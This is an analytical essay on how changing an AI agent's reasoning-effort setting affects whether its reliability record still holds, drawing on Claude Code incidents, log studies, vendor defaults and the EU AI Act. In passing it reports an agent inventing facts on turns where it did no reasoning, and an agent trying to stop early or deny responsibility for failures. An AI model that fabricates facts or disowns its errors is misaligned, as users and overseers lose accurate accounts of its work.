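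Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model had access only to its latest block of reasoning. Users found the model forgetful and repetitive.

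Zeng and colleagues deleted all the earlier reasoning from Kimi K3's trajectories and had the model write its next step 16 times with and without it. The deletion significantly changed the next action on 25% of turns in software repairs and 38% in general tool use, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude may depend on its earlier reasoning more or less than Kimi K3 does.

The third change added a prompt instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. When the company later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

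The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began nine days after Anthropic reversed the first. Each affected different sessions, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. Users had even less information. Someone who switched back to high effort in late March could still have hit the deletion bug, and might have concluded that effort wasn't the problem.

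Some users suspected Anthropic of saving computing power for newer models, which the company denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Willison (2026) stressed that all three faults lay in the harness, not the models. That's correct, but it doesn't help an operator much, because a reliability record describes the whole agent, which had changed.

### What 6,852 sessions can show

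Before Anthropic published its explanation, users had tried to measure the decline themselves. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Ben Vanik, whom Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits with the data analysis, posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions:

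| | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

About three quarters of the drop in reads per edit, from 6.6 to 2.0, came before Anthropic lowered the default effort setting on 4 March. The agent was already down to 3.2 in the last full week before that date. The lower default therefore doesn't explain most of the drop, although skipping steps, such as reading a file before editing it, is the error we would expect from lower effort.

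The analysis gives a different cause. Between 5 and 12 March, Anthropic gradually stopped showing users the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny (posting as bcherny), Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that this affected only the display and that the model reasoned as before. Anthropic began hiding the reasoning a day after the default effort changed, so the effects of lower effort could easily look like those of hidden reasoning.

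Vanik also estimated that the typical length of the reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February. Cherny didn't dispute this and offered two causes. One was adaptive thinking, which became the default with the release of Opus 4.6 on 9 February. The other was the move to medium effort, which he dated to 3 March, too late to explain a drop in February. Adaptive thinking may well account for much of the early decline, but it arrived together with a new model, and we can't separate their effects using these logs.

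Vanik's work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. His monthly requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Because he had more sessions to watch and the tasks were different, some of the measures could have worsened even if the agent had not changed.

The most dramatic figure is the weakest evidence. Vanik wrote a script that blocked the agent whenever it tried to stop early or deny responsibility for a failure, and the script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each trigger phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script unsurprisingly found nothing from before those incidents. Claude also wrote the analysis, using the logs of a user who was already unhappy with Claude.

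File reads fell enough that something in these sessions probably changed. Attributing part of the fall to effort would have required running the same tasks at medium and high effort with everything else fixed.

### A new model behind the same request

Suppose the shop had left the effort setting blank and moved from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5. Only the model name in its requests would change, but the effort would fall from high to medium, the same reduction the engineer made deliberately. OpenAI made a larger cut to its default with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which defaulted to no reasoning where earlier models had defaulted to medium.

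The default can also depend on the product. As of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 defaulted to xhigh effort in Claude Code and high effort through the API. A developer who tested a task in Claude Code and then built an agent for it on the API, without setting the effort level in either, would have deployed the agent at a lower level than they had tested.

Naming the level explicitly prevents this, but the same name can still produce different behavior on a new model. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium, where it does only what the user asked for. An agent that did useful extra work at medium on the older model could stop doing it after the upgrade. An upgrade can also improve performance at a given level. Claude Fable 5 at its lower levels often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. For several recent models, including Sonnet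 5.5 with its recalibrated levels, Anthropic tells operators to rerun their own tests at each level instead of carrying over the old setting.

Each effort name may stand for a precise number. In his reply, Cherny called the medium default on Opus 4.6 "effort=85". Anthropic's effort documentation gives no such numbers, so an outsider can't check whether the number for "medium" has changed.

### Testing whether a blank setting matches the default

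In Moon's comparison on Claude Sonnet 5, requests that explicitly set effort to "high" cost more than requests that left the setting blank, even though "high" is the default and the two should have the same effect. The paper treats what an API customer buys as a contract. Its terms include the model requested, the model actually served, the effort level or its absence, the output limit, the prompt, the prices and the date. Changing any term makes a different contract, even if the model's name stays the same.

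Moon fixed the analysis plan before looking at the results and collected all 300 Sonnet calls on 18 July 2026. Five calls on the same math problem aren't independent, so the confidence intervals come from resampling the 30 problems, keeping each problem's calls together. Sonnet got 139 of 150 answers right with the setting at "high" and 137 with it blank. The confidence interval for this difference of 1.3 percentage points runs from −2.7 to +4.7, so the test found no clear difference in accuracy but could have missed a modest one.

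The cost gap averaged about 15%, but the median costs were nearly equal, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so most of the gap came from a few expensive calls. Moon doesn't claim that naming the level caused the gap, because the "high" request also came first in the queue in every pair. If the gap was due to chance, two batches of 150 calls at the same effort can differ in cost by 15%, and a change of that size in an operator's bill is weak evidence that the effort setting changed.

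### Software that translates the setting

Many operators reach a model through other software, which may have its own way of expressing effort. Docker's agent tool has a single field called `thinking_budget` for every vendor, and translates its value for each one. These are some of the results according to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, which covers models up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 (Amazon Bedrock is Amazon's cloud service for running models):

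| The operator writes | Model | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| high | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock | sends a budget of 16,384 tokens |
| xhigh or max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock | sends 32,768 tokens for either |
| 16,384 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | switches to adaptive thinking and logs a warning |
| 16,384 tokens | OpenAI's reasoning models | stops with an error |
| none | GPT-5.5 | sends no setting, so the model uses its default |
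| high | Grok or Mistral models | accepts the value but never sends it |

The error is the safest of these outcomes because the operator finds out immediately. The Grok and Mistral case is the worst. The level in the configuration file is "high", the tool reports no error, and anyone who copies that level into a reliability record will record a setting the model never received. The GPT-5.5 case is nearly as misleading, because an operator who asks for no reasoning gets, and pays for, the model's default of medium.

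### Changes during a session

The level can also change partway through a task. In Docker's tool, pressing Shift+Tab moves the model to the next effort level for the rest of the session without changing the configuration file. In Claude Code, a user can set the level in a settings file, change it with a command, or include the word "ultrathink" in a message to get high effort for one turn. Anthropic's API lets the harness change the level from any point on by inserting an instruction between messages.

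According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for confirmation when changing the effort level would waste stored input. On the newest models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the stored input usually remains usable, so Claude Code applies the new level without asking. Users of those models no longer get a reminder that they are changing how the agent works.

One trajectory can therefore contain several effort levels. If the shop's harness raises effort for disputes and lowers it for routine lookups, a record of "high" is wrong for part of every attempt.

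### Requested and effective effort

In the cases so far, either the requested effort changed or the setting that reached the model did. The effective effort can also change when every request arrives as the operator wrote it.

Some Claude Code users sent Anthropic feedback on sessions with poor results, and Cherny read five transcripts. Every request in them had asked for high effort. But on the turns where Claude invented facts, such as a version number for a payment company's API and a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny attributed the errors to adaptive thinking allotting too little reasoning to some turns.

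We can't tell from this how dangerous a turn without reasoning is. The users picked these sessions because something had gone wrong, and Cherny didn't report how many turns without reasoning were fine. As a workaround, he suggested switching off adaptive thinking and giving the model a fixed budget. One user reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results.

Moon found the same kind of variation across identical requests. On one math problem, the five calls at explicit high effort ranged in cost from $0.0006 to $0.39, a factor of about 600, and only the expensive call gave the right answer. With the setting blank, all five calls were cheap and wrong. Moon chose this problem as an illustration after seeing the results, so it isn't typical. But across all 30 problems, 9 of the 150 Sonnet calls explicitly set to high effort had no recorded reasoning tokens.

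The harness can also change effective effort. Zeng and colleagues found their fourfold difference in Kimi K3's reasoning by running it in five harnesses at one effort level. On software repairs, the share of steps the agent spent recovering from problems also differed by about 20 percentage points between harnesses. This was partly because three of the harnesses started the agent in the wrong Python environment, so its programs failed to load and it had to try again. An operator who updates a harness may therefore change how much the model reasons and what it does, even if the configured effort level stays the same.

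### What hidden reasoning leaves to check

An operator who suspects a change can check the responses, since some models return the effort level that the vendor applied. When Moon left the setting blank in requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, all three responses listed the effort as medium, which confirmed the documented default. Checking the returned level rules out a lost or mistranslated setting, but it doesn't show how much the model reasoned.

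The count of reasoning tokens is more informative, but a count of zero is ambiguous. Moon also sent a simple request with no effort setting to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and both reported zero reasoning tokens. According to the documentation, thinking is off by default on Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 uses adaptive thinking and could have used none for such a simple request. Because the two responses looked the same, the test couldn't confirm either description.

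An operator who could read the agent's reasoning could answer more questions, such as whether it considered the courier's delay before it refused a refund. But in the trajectories that Zeng and colleagues collected, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a summary of its reasoning, and the Claude models returned none of theirs. Vanik had to estimate the length of Claude's hidden reasoning from the signature, a string of characters attached to each reasoning block. In 7,146 blocks where he had both, the length of the signature was closely correlated with the length of the reasoning (0.97). This method relies on an undocumented relationship that Anthropic could change at any time, and it can't show what the model was thinking.

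Waiting for errors to accumulate is a slow way to notice a change. Suppose the shop audits 100 refund decisions a week and the agent's success rate drops from 90% to 85%. The expected number of errors rises from 10 to 15, but a single week with 15 errors is weak evidence of a drop. Even at an unchanged 90%, a week with 15 or more errors happens about 7% of the time, or nearly four times a year.

The agent's actions can reveal a change much sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent used to open the courier's tracking page in 95% of late-parcel disputes and now does so in 60%. In a week with 20 disputes, that is a fall from 19 to 12, which would almost never happen by chance. This is also why the file reads in Vanik's logs were worth counting despite the confounds. The shop can't identify the cause from such a count, but it can see that its agent no longer works the way it did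 in testing.

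## When does a changed setting make a different system?

Lowering an agent's effort setting from high to medium leaves its weights the same but changes its behavior, and the operator has to measure by how much. Whether the result is "the same system" depends on why the operator is asking. An operator who wants to rely on an old reliability record needs to know whether it still supports a particular claim, such as "the agent gets 90% of refund requests right". The record may still support some claims but not others.

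### Four senses of "same system"

One way to decide whether two systems are the same is to compare their weights. By this standard the shop's agent hasn't changed, and Sun and colleagues apply it too when they write that effort adjusts computation "without changing the underlying model". But outsiders often can't check the weights. According to *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a provider retired the V4 Flash weights on 10 September 2026 and began routing that model name to a successor, and callers could see no change. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, compared the server's list of models with a fixed record before and after each turn. This check couldn't establish which weights had produced a given response, because the requests named a tag that can be moved to another model.

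If systems are compared by configuration, whether a change in reasoning effort makes a different system depends on which settings the configuration includes. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) defines a configuration as one model in one harness at one reasoning effort, so the same model and harness at high and medium effort are two configurations. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an "algorithmic fingerprint" for agents. Its definition allows for configuration parameters, but its example consists of a hash of the model, its architecture and a version tag, none of which changes with effort.

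Two systems can have the same distribution of behavior. Let P_e(t | x) be the chance that the agent at effort e produces trajectory t on request x. High and medium are the same in this sense if, for every request and trajectory,

P_high(t | x) = P_medium(t | x)

Any setting that changes the length of the reasoning fails this test, so in practice people compare selected features, such as decisions and tool calls, and allow some tolerance. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) similarly defines an agent's identity as the attributes that stay constant or within a small margin over time.

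A well-known problem with tolerances is that small changes add up. If the shop tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and makes three changes that each cause a 2-point drop, every version passes when compared with the one before, but the last is 6 points worse than the one the shop tested. The shop therefore has to compare each new version with the one it originally tested.

Finally, two systems can be the same for a given claim if the evidence that justifies the claim about one also justifies it about the other. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a claim precise enough for this test. In the example, a company accepts one version of a support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on its chance of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The decision holds for stated customers, for a stated period and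 within stated "change limits".

| Same in what respect? | How the shop could check | High compared with medium |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | rely on the vendor | same |
| Configuration | compare the settings | different |
| Behavior | run both levels on the same requests | unknown until tested |
| Claim: "never pays more than $200 without approval" (the harness enforces this) | inspect the harness | same |
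| Claim: "gets 90% of requests right" | find out what the change does | not yet justified |

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) identifies an agent with its identity, memory and executable code, and treats the model and harness as replaceable. On this view, the shop could replace the whole model and keep the same agent. This is a sensible way to decide which agent owns an unfinished refund, but it doesn't help with reliability, since the paper grants that the model and harness shape the agent's current behavior and capability.

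An agent's behavior can often identify its configuration. In *Science Prediction Universe*, a classifier given only working habits, such as the number of searches, picked the right one of ten configurations for 66% of runs, compared with 12% for always guessing the most common one. But those configurations differ in their models, so the result doesn't show that effort alone changes behavior enough to be recognized. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) fingerprints the model behind a coding agent partly by how the agent checks its own changes. Effort also affects checking, so a fingerprint taken at high effort might not match the same model at low effort.

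### The argument for "different"

The case for treating the agent at medium as a different system goes like this:

1. A reliability record is evidence about the process that produced it.
2. Changing effort changes that process.
3. Evidence about one process supports a claim about another only as far as the effect of the difference is known.
4. So after a change of effort, the record supports the old claims only as far as the effect of the change is known.

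The first premise has published support. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, holds that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. Zhao also ties reliability evidence to the assessed configuration. Neither source lists effort among the settings that make up a configuration, so applying the premise to effort goes beyond what they wrote, as does the rest of the argument.

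The problem with the first premise is the phrase "the process", because each of the shop's 1,600 test attempts belongs to many groups, such as attempts by this model, attempts by this model at high, and attempts by this model at high on late parcels. The success rate can differ between groups, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that the agent has a success rate only given a kind of request, an effort level, a harness and so on. He concedes that this leaves the practical problem of which conditions to use. For the shop's next late parcel at medium, the best-matching group has no recorded attempts, and every larger group contains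 only attempts at high.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues more optimistically that statistical tools can minimize the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. These tools would help the shop forecast its monthly errors, but only after it has some results at the medium setting.

### Which attempts belong together

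Attempts can be pooled if their outcomes are exchangeable, a test that comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable for a given person if reordering the outcomes wouldn't change the probability that person assigns to the sequence. Exchangeable outcomes needn't be independent, so past outcomes can change the prediction for the next one. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased 75% toward heads or 75% toward tails. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 50%. After one head it is 62.5%, because the coin is now more likely to be the one that favors heads.

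The shop can treat its attempts at high effort as roughly exchangeable if the mix of requests is stable. An operator who knows that effort affects tool calls and errors shouldn't pool them with attempts at medium effort, because pooling assumes that swapping the labels "high" and "medium" on any two attempts wouldn't change what the operator expects.

De Finetti's weaker condition, partial exchangeability, fits the case better. It treats attempts as interchangeable within an effort level but not between levels. The record at high then still affects what the shop should expect at medium, by an amount that depends on how closely the shop thinks the two success rates are linked. The first premise is therefore true, but it is easy to read too much into it. The record is strong evidence about the agent at high and weaker evidence about the agent at medium.

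Changing the effort setting usually changes the agent's process. It doesn't when two level names give the model the same input, as medium and high do on Kimi K3, or when software drops the setting before it reaches the model. In other cases, measured changes in tool calls and errors are evidence that the process changed. A change in process doesn't show whether the outcomes get worse.

### Carrying a finding across the change

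The third premise raises the question of what it takes to know the effect of a difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, studied this for populations. They call a finding transportable if researchers can legitimately apply a causal effect learned from experiments in one population to another that they can only observe. Their "selection diagrams" show what causes what and mark where the two populations differ. The position of those marks determines whether the finding carries over and with what correction. The method extends naturally to effort settings, which Pearl and Bareinboim didn't write about.

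The easy case is a change in the mix of requests. If the agent handles each kind of request as well as before, the shop can reweight its old results:

new success rate = sum over kinds of request of (new share × old success rate)

A system's average accuracy can vary widely with the mix of tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose tasks were 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second would see an average of 84%, while a user with the opposite mix would see 62%. Both would be running the same configuration, so a fixed configuration isn't enough to keep a record valid.

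A change of effort puts the mark somewhere else in the diagram, on the agent's own decisions, and no reweighting of requests will correct for that. The shop can still make a correction if the change acts only through something it can observe. Take the earlier invented figures, in which the agent opened the courier's tracking page in 95% of late-parcel disputes before a change and in 60% after it, and let the change be from high to medium. Suppose also that the agent is right 95% of the time when it opens the page and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If nothing else differs:

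- success at high = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 93%
- success at medium = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 77%

The shop gets the second figure by counting tool calls at medium, without grading any decisions made at that setting. But if the agent also reads the page less carefully at medium, and is right only 85% of the time after opening it, the true figure is 71%. The shop couldn't learn this from the old record. The calculation also assumes that the disputes where the agent skips the page at medium are no harder than the few where it skipped the page at high.

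So the shop can still use its old figure after a large effect, as long as it knows the size of that effect. If it knows that medium effort lowers its score on disputes by 16 points, it can correct the figure. Without any knowledge of the effect, it has no justified figure for medium, even if the real effect is zero.

Published proposals for handling a changed model differ in strictness. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) treats all earlier evidence as expired and requires new validation when the model behind an agent gets a new version. Srivastava invalidates evidence in proportion to the size of the change and to how much the evidence depends on the changed part. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adjusts what the agent may do. In its example, a trading agent whose model has just been replaced may still analyze and recommend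 but loses permission to place orders. A second trader with a different tolerance for risk might allow simulated trades. For a change in effort, which leaves the model's weights the same, Srivastava's proportional approach seems more reasonable than expiring all the evidence.

### Objections

None of the following objections comes from the papers above, although published results strengthen several of them.

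One objection to treating a changed effort setting as a new system is that prompts vary too. Every customer writes a different email, and if every new input made a new system, nobody could ever accumulate a track record. The objection is especially hard to answer for Claude models, because their effort level is itself part of the prompt. Formatting can also matter more than effort usually does. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formats with the same meaning changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an old model, by up to 76 percentage points. If a change in formatting doesn't make a new system, it is unclear why a change to "medium" effort should.

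Zhao's account of reliability gives most of the answer. A reliability claim covers a distribution of requests, including the different ways customers phrase the same request, each weighted by how often it occurs. The shop's 200 old emails varied in wording, so its 90% already averages over wording. Every attempt ran at high effort, so the 90% doesn't average over effort. The important distinction is between variation that the record sampled and variation that it didn't, whether we call the thing that varies an input or a setting. A drawback of this answer is that effort loses any special status. A sudden influx of emails in a language that the tests never included would put the record in doubt just as much as a change in effort.

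The developer trained and tested the model across the whole range of effort levels, so an operator who switches to medium has good reason to expect that nothing will break, and to trust the old record more than after a switch to an unrelated model. The operator still has reason to retest, because lower effort is meant to trade away some performance, and it can affect whether the agent does the checks that would catch its errors. The developer also tested the model on its own tasks, which may differ from the operator's. Anthropic tested medium effort before making it the default in Claude Code, and still had to reverse the decision.

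The objection from noise is harder to answer. The agent at high doesn't reproduce its own results from one run to the next, and the reversals that Sun and colleagues saw between levels occurred at about the rate expected by chance. If two runs at high differ as much as a run at high and a run at medium, there seems to be little reason to call medium a different system. It's also easy to mistake noise for an effect. The research behind *Persona-Execution Separation* first attributed a difference in how quickly agents finished to the model, then to temperature (a setting for randomness in the output), but a follow-up with eight runs per condition found no discernible effect of either.

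For a single refund, the objection is right, and run-to-run variation may well matter more than the effort level. But over many refunds the variation mostly cancels out, while a shift in the success rate doesn't. Over 10,000 independent refunds, an agent that is right 90% of the time makes about 1,000 errors, give or take 60. At 85%, it makes about 1,500. The shop still has to measure the run-to-run variation first, as *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) does by rerunning the unchanged agent in a fresh session.

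Lastly, changing the setting makes no difference on easy tasks. In the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, each of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested solved between 10 and 20 of the 44 tasks at every level. If most refund emails are like those tasks, the change should matter little to the shop. The argument already allows for this, because the whole record still applies where the setting is known to have no effect. But Sun and colleagues could identify those tasks only by running them at every level, and the shop has run its requests at only one.

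### Hard cases

The weights are the same in all of these cases, so comparing them can't tell us whether a changed setting makes a different system. The verdicts come from applying the argument above, not from published findings.

If the shop raises effort from high to max, the configuration has changed as much as it would after a cut, so the agent's track record doesn't carry over automatically. The direction of the change affects which claims the shop should recheck first. The claim "at least 90% right" is more likely to hold at max than at medium, because average success rarely falls much at higher effort. But a claim such as "the agent opens only the records it needs" is more likely to fail after an increase than after a cut, given how much more often GPT-5.6 Sol searched for existing answers at xhigh.

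On a saturated task, both levels get full marks. Suppose the shop's agent answers all 60 test questions about opening hours correctly at both high and medium. The two are then the same system for the claim "it passes this test", but they might not be for a claim about its failure rate in use. Srivastava calculates that no failures in 60 attempts still leaves a 95% upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, so the agent could fail one question in 1,000 at high and one in 50 at medium without the test showing it. The test also doesn't support any conclusion about disputes over late parcels.

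Now suppose the main agent stays at high effort, and the shop lowers effort only for a sub-agent, a helper that reads the courier's page and writes a short report. This changes the system's configuration, but only in one known place. If the main agent sees only the report, the shop can compare the helper's reports at the two levels. The record of the main agent's decisions carries over if the reports are equally accurate and complete, but not if they contain a new kind of error, such as a missing delivery date, because the main agent has never had to handle that error. Srivastava's framework suits this case because it records which components each piece of evidence depends on. The evidence for the harness's payment limit doesn't depend on the helper, so it would stay valid.

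Adaptive thinking varies the amount of reasoning from turn to turn, but that doesn't give the shop a new system on every turn. The process that the tests sampled includes how the agent decides how long to reason. Changing the effort level changes how the model allocates reasoning. Sun and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5 at low, medium, high and xhigh effort with adaptive thinking on at all four levels, so each score reflects a way of allocating reasoning rather than a fixed amount of it.

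The same reasoning applies to a fixed rule that sets the level. For example, a harness might run every request at medium but switch to high whenever the order date and the customer's account conflict. If the shop tests the agent with this rule in place, the record covers the model and the rule together, and switching from medium to high is normal operation. With laddering, the record also depends on the check that triggers the second attempt. Editing the rule or the check changes the system, even if the two levels stay the same. An engineer who changes the level by hand whenever the bill looks high isn't following a testable rule.

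Some fixed rules still produce misleading records. Suppose the harness uses high effort until the month's budget runs out and medium after that. The log will show good weeks followed by bad ones, and the month's average will be wrong for both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point against exchangeability, the assumption that the order of outcomes doesn't matter. If a coin's first 20 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, it's reasonable to expect the pattern to continue. The shop would have to keep separate figures for the two parts of the month. A rule that chooses the effort level based on the request is easier to work with, because if disputes become more common, the shop can reweight its results by kind of request.

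## What do existing rules say about a changed setting?

The EU's AI Act, the US rules for medical software and the US guidance for bank models all deal with changes to a system after someone has approved it. None of the provisions discussed here mentions reasoning effort, thinking budgets or any similar setting, so applying them to lowering the effort setting from high to medium takes some interpretation. The AI Act and the medical rules can be applied fairly directly, but the bank guidance excludes generative AI. The refund shop falls under none of the three.

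### Which agents the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applications, assess credit or serve as safety components in regulated products. Most AI systems pose limited to no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Deciding refunds isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so this section uses a recruiting agent as its example.

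The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A firm that builds its own CV-sifting agent on a general-purpose model counts as a provider, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

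These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the articles on instructions and logs.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". That test is hard to apply to older agents, because whether a modification is substantial depends partly on what the provider planned in its conformity assessment, and an older agent may never have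 been assessed.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) contains the definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces in full. A change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

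Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. The idea comes from EU product law. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, summarizes the older rule of thumb. A change is substantial if the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't cover it, it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and the product now needs extra safeguards. The same product guidance lets a manufacturer keep test results for anything the change doesn't affect. By that logic, a provider that lowered the effort setting could keep its documentation of the training data but would need new accuracy tests.

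Article 43(4) also has an exception for planned changes, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Lowering effort doesn't involve learning, so a provider would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition.

The two tests may differ in strictness. Under recital 128, the provider of a learning system is expected to have assessed the planned changes as well as determined them, while under the definition it only needs to have foreseen or planned them. Suppose a provider tests its agent only at high effort, but writes in its assessment that deployers may choose any effort level. It has foreseen medium effort without assessing it. If that were enough, a provider could exempt almost any change by mentioning it, so the stricter reading seems better,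 though the text doesn't settle the question.

### One recruiting agent, two assessments

A vendor sells a retailer an agent that reads job applications, checks qualifications against a public register and ranks the candidates. The retailer pays for the tokens, and after a few months it moves the agent from high to medium. (The figures below are invented.)

In one version, the vendor assessed the agent at both high and medium effort. The agent ranked candidates correctly in 90% of test cases at high and 86% at medium. The vendor also checked error rates for different groups of applicants at each level, and included all of these results in the instructions. The retailer's change was planned in that assessment, so it isn't a substantial modification, even though the agent now makes more mistakes.

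In the other version, the vendor assessed only the high setting, so the change is unplanned and the result depends on whether it "affects" compliance. If accuracy falls to 86%, the 90% in the instructions is wrong for the way the retailer runs the agent, which is a good argument that compliance is affected. If accuracy and error rates stay the same, compliance probably isn't affected. However, the average could hide a problem if the agent skips the register more often for foreign qualifications at medium. Foreign applicants would then do worse while the overall score hardly changed.

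The retailer can't know which of these has happened without testing the medium setting, so it could switch to it without knowing whether it has made a substantial modification.

The word "affected" is also vague. It could mean that the system no longer meets a requirement, or that it meets the requirement less well than before. Recital 128 refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, which is a lower threshold. CERRE recommends that official guidance focus on significant effects on performance, bias or robustness, but this has no legal force.

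The closest published example is also from CERRE. In it, a human resources department uses the vendor's own interface to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may shift the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The paper leaves open whether the change is a substantial modification. A menu for choosing the effort level raises the same question, because a vendor that provides one expects deployers to change the level but may not have tested every option.

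CERRE also lists types of change that might alter a system's risks, including new tools, different filters and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". The list doesn't include effort. The effort level is part of the prompt on Claude models, but lowering it is more likely to remove a capability than to unlock one.

### Who is responsible for the change

Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Changing the one-word effort setting could therefore give the retailer the vendor's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a new conformity assessment. Data Protection Report notes that substantial modification generally isn't possible with off-the-shelf tools built for a specific function. An agent whose effort setting the deployer can change may be an exception.

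| Who moves the agent to medium | Assessment covered both levels | Assessment covered only high |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor of the agent | planned change | new assessment if compliance is affected |
| The retailer | normal use, if the instructions allow it | may become the provider if compliance is affected |
| The model's developer, by changing the default | planned change, if medium was within the assessed range | unclear who is responsible |

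The bottom row applies if the recruiting agent leaves the setting blank, so neither the vendor nor the retailer has done anything. The definition covers "a change to an AI system" without specifying who makes it, but someone becomes a provider under Article 25 only if they make the modification. The model's developer may not know that the recruiting agent exists.

A contract could deal with this. Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical assistance the provider needs to comply. The article doesn't mention defaults, but the provider could reasonably ask for advance notice of a new one. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

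They also expanded the original provider's duty to help a new one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A retailer that became the provider by switching to medium effort would need this help. Original providers are exempt if they clearly specified that their system wasn't to be changed into a high-risk one, but this doesn't seem to fit a recruiting agent that was high-risk from the start.

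The rules are less clear if the retailer lowers effort only for a helper agent. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). If the same approach applied to modifications, lowering the helper's effort would count as a change to the whole system. CERRE's example of a hospital that links four AI systems shows why this could matter. One system estimates the risk of surgery, and its developer recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance. Another system uses those estimates to raise alarms after surgery, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

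### Instructions and logs

A change can break the rules on use even if it isn't a substantial modification. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions specify high effort, the retailer can't simply run the agent at medium. If they don't mention an effort level, it's hard to say that medium violates them.

The instructions should probably mention the effort setting. Article 13 requires the provider to state the accuracy it tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. A provider that knows its agent does worse at medium effort has found such a circumstance, though applying the article to effort is an inference. The provider must also describe any changes it determined in advance at the initial assessment.

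The logging rules are less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, and help the provider and deployer to monitor the system. A change of effort could be a substantial modification, so a log that doesn't record when the level changed would arguably fall short. But the article doesn't list the effort level as something to record, and it doesn't require a count of reasoning tokens.

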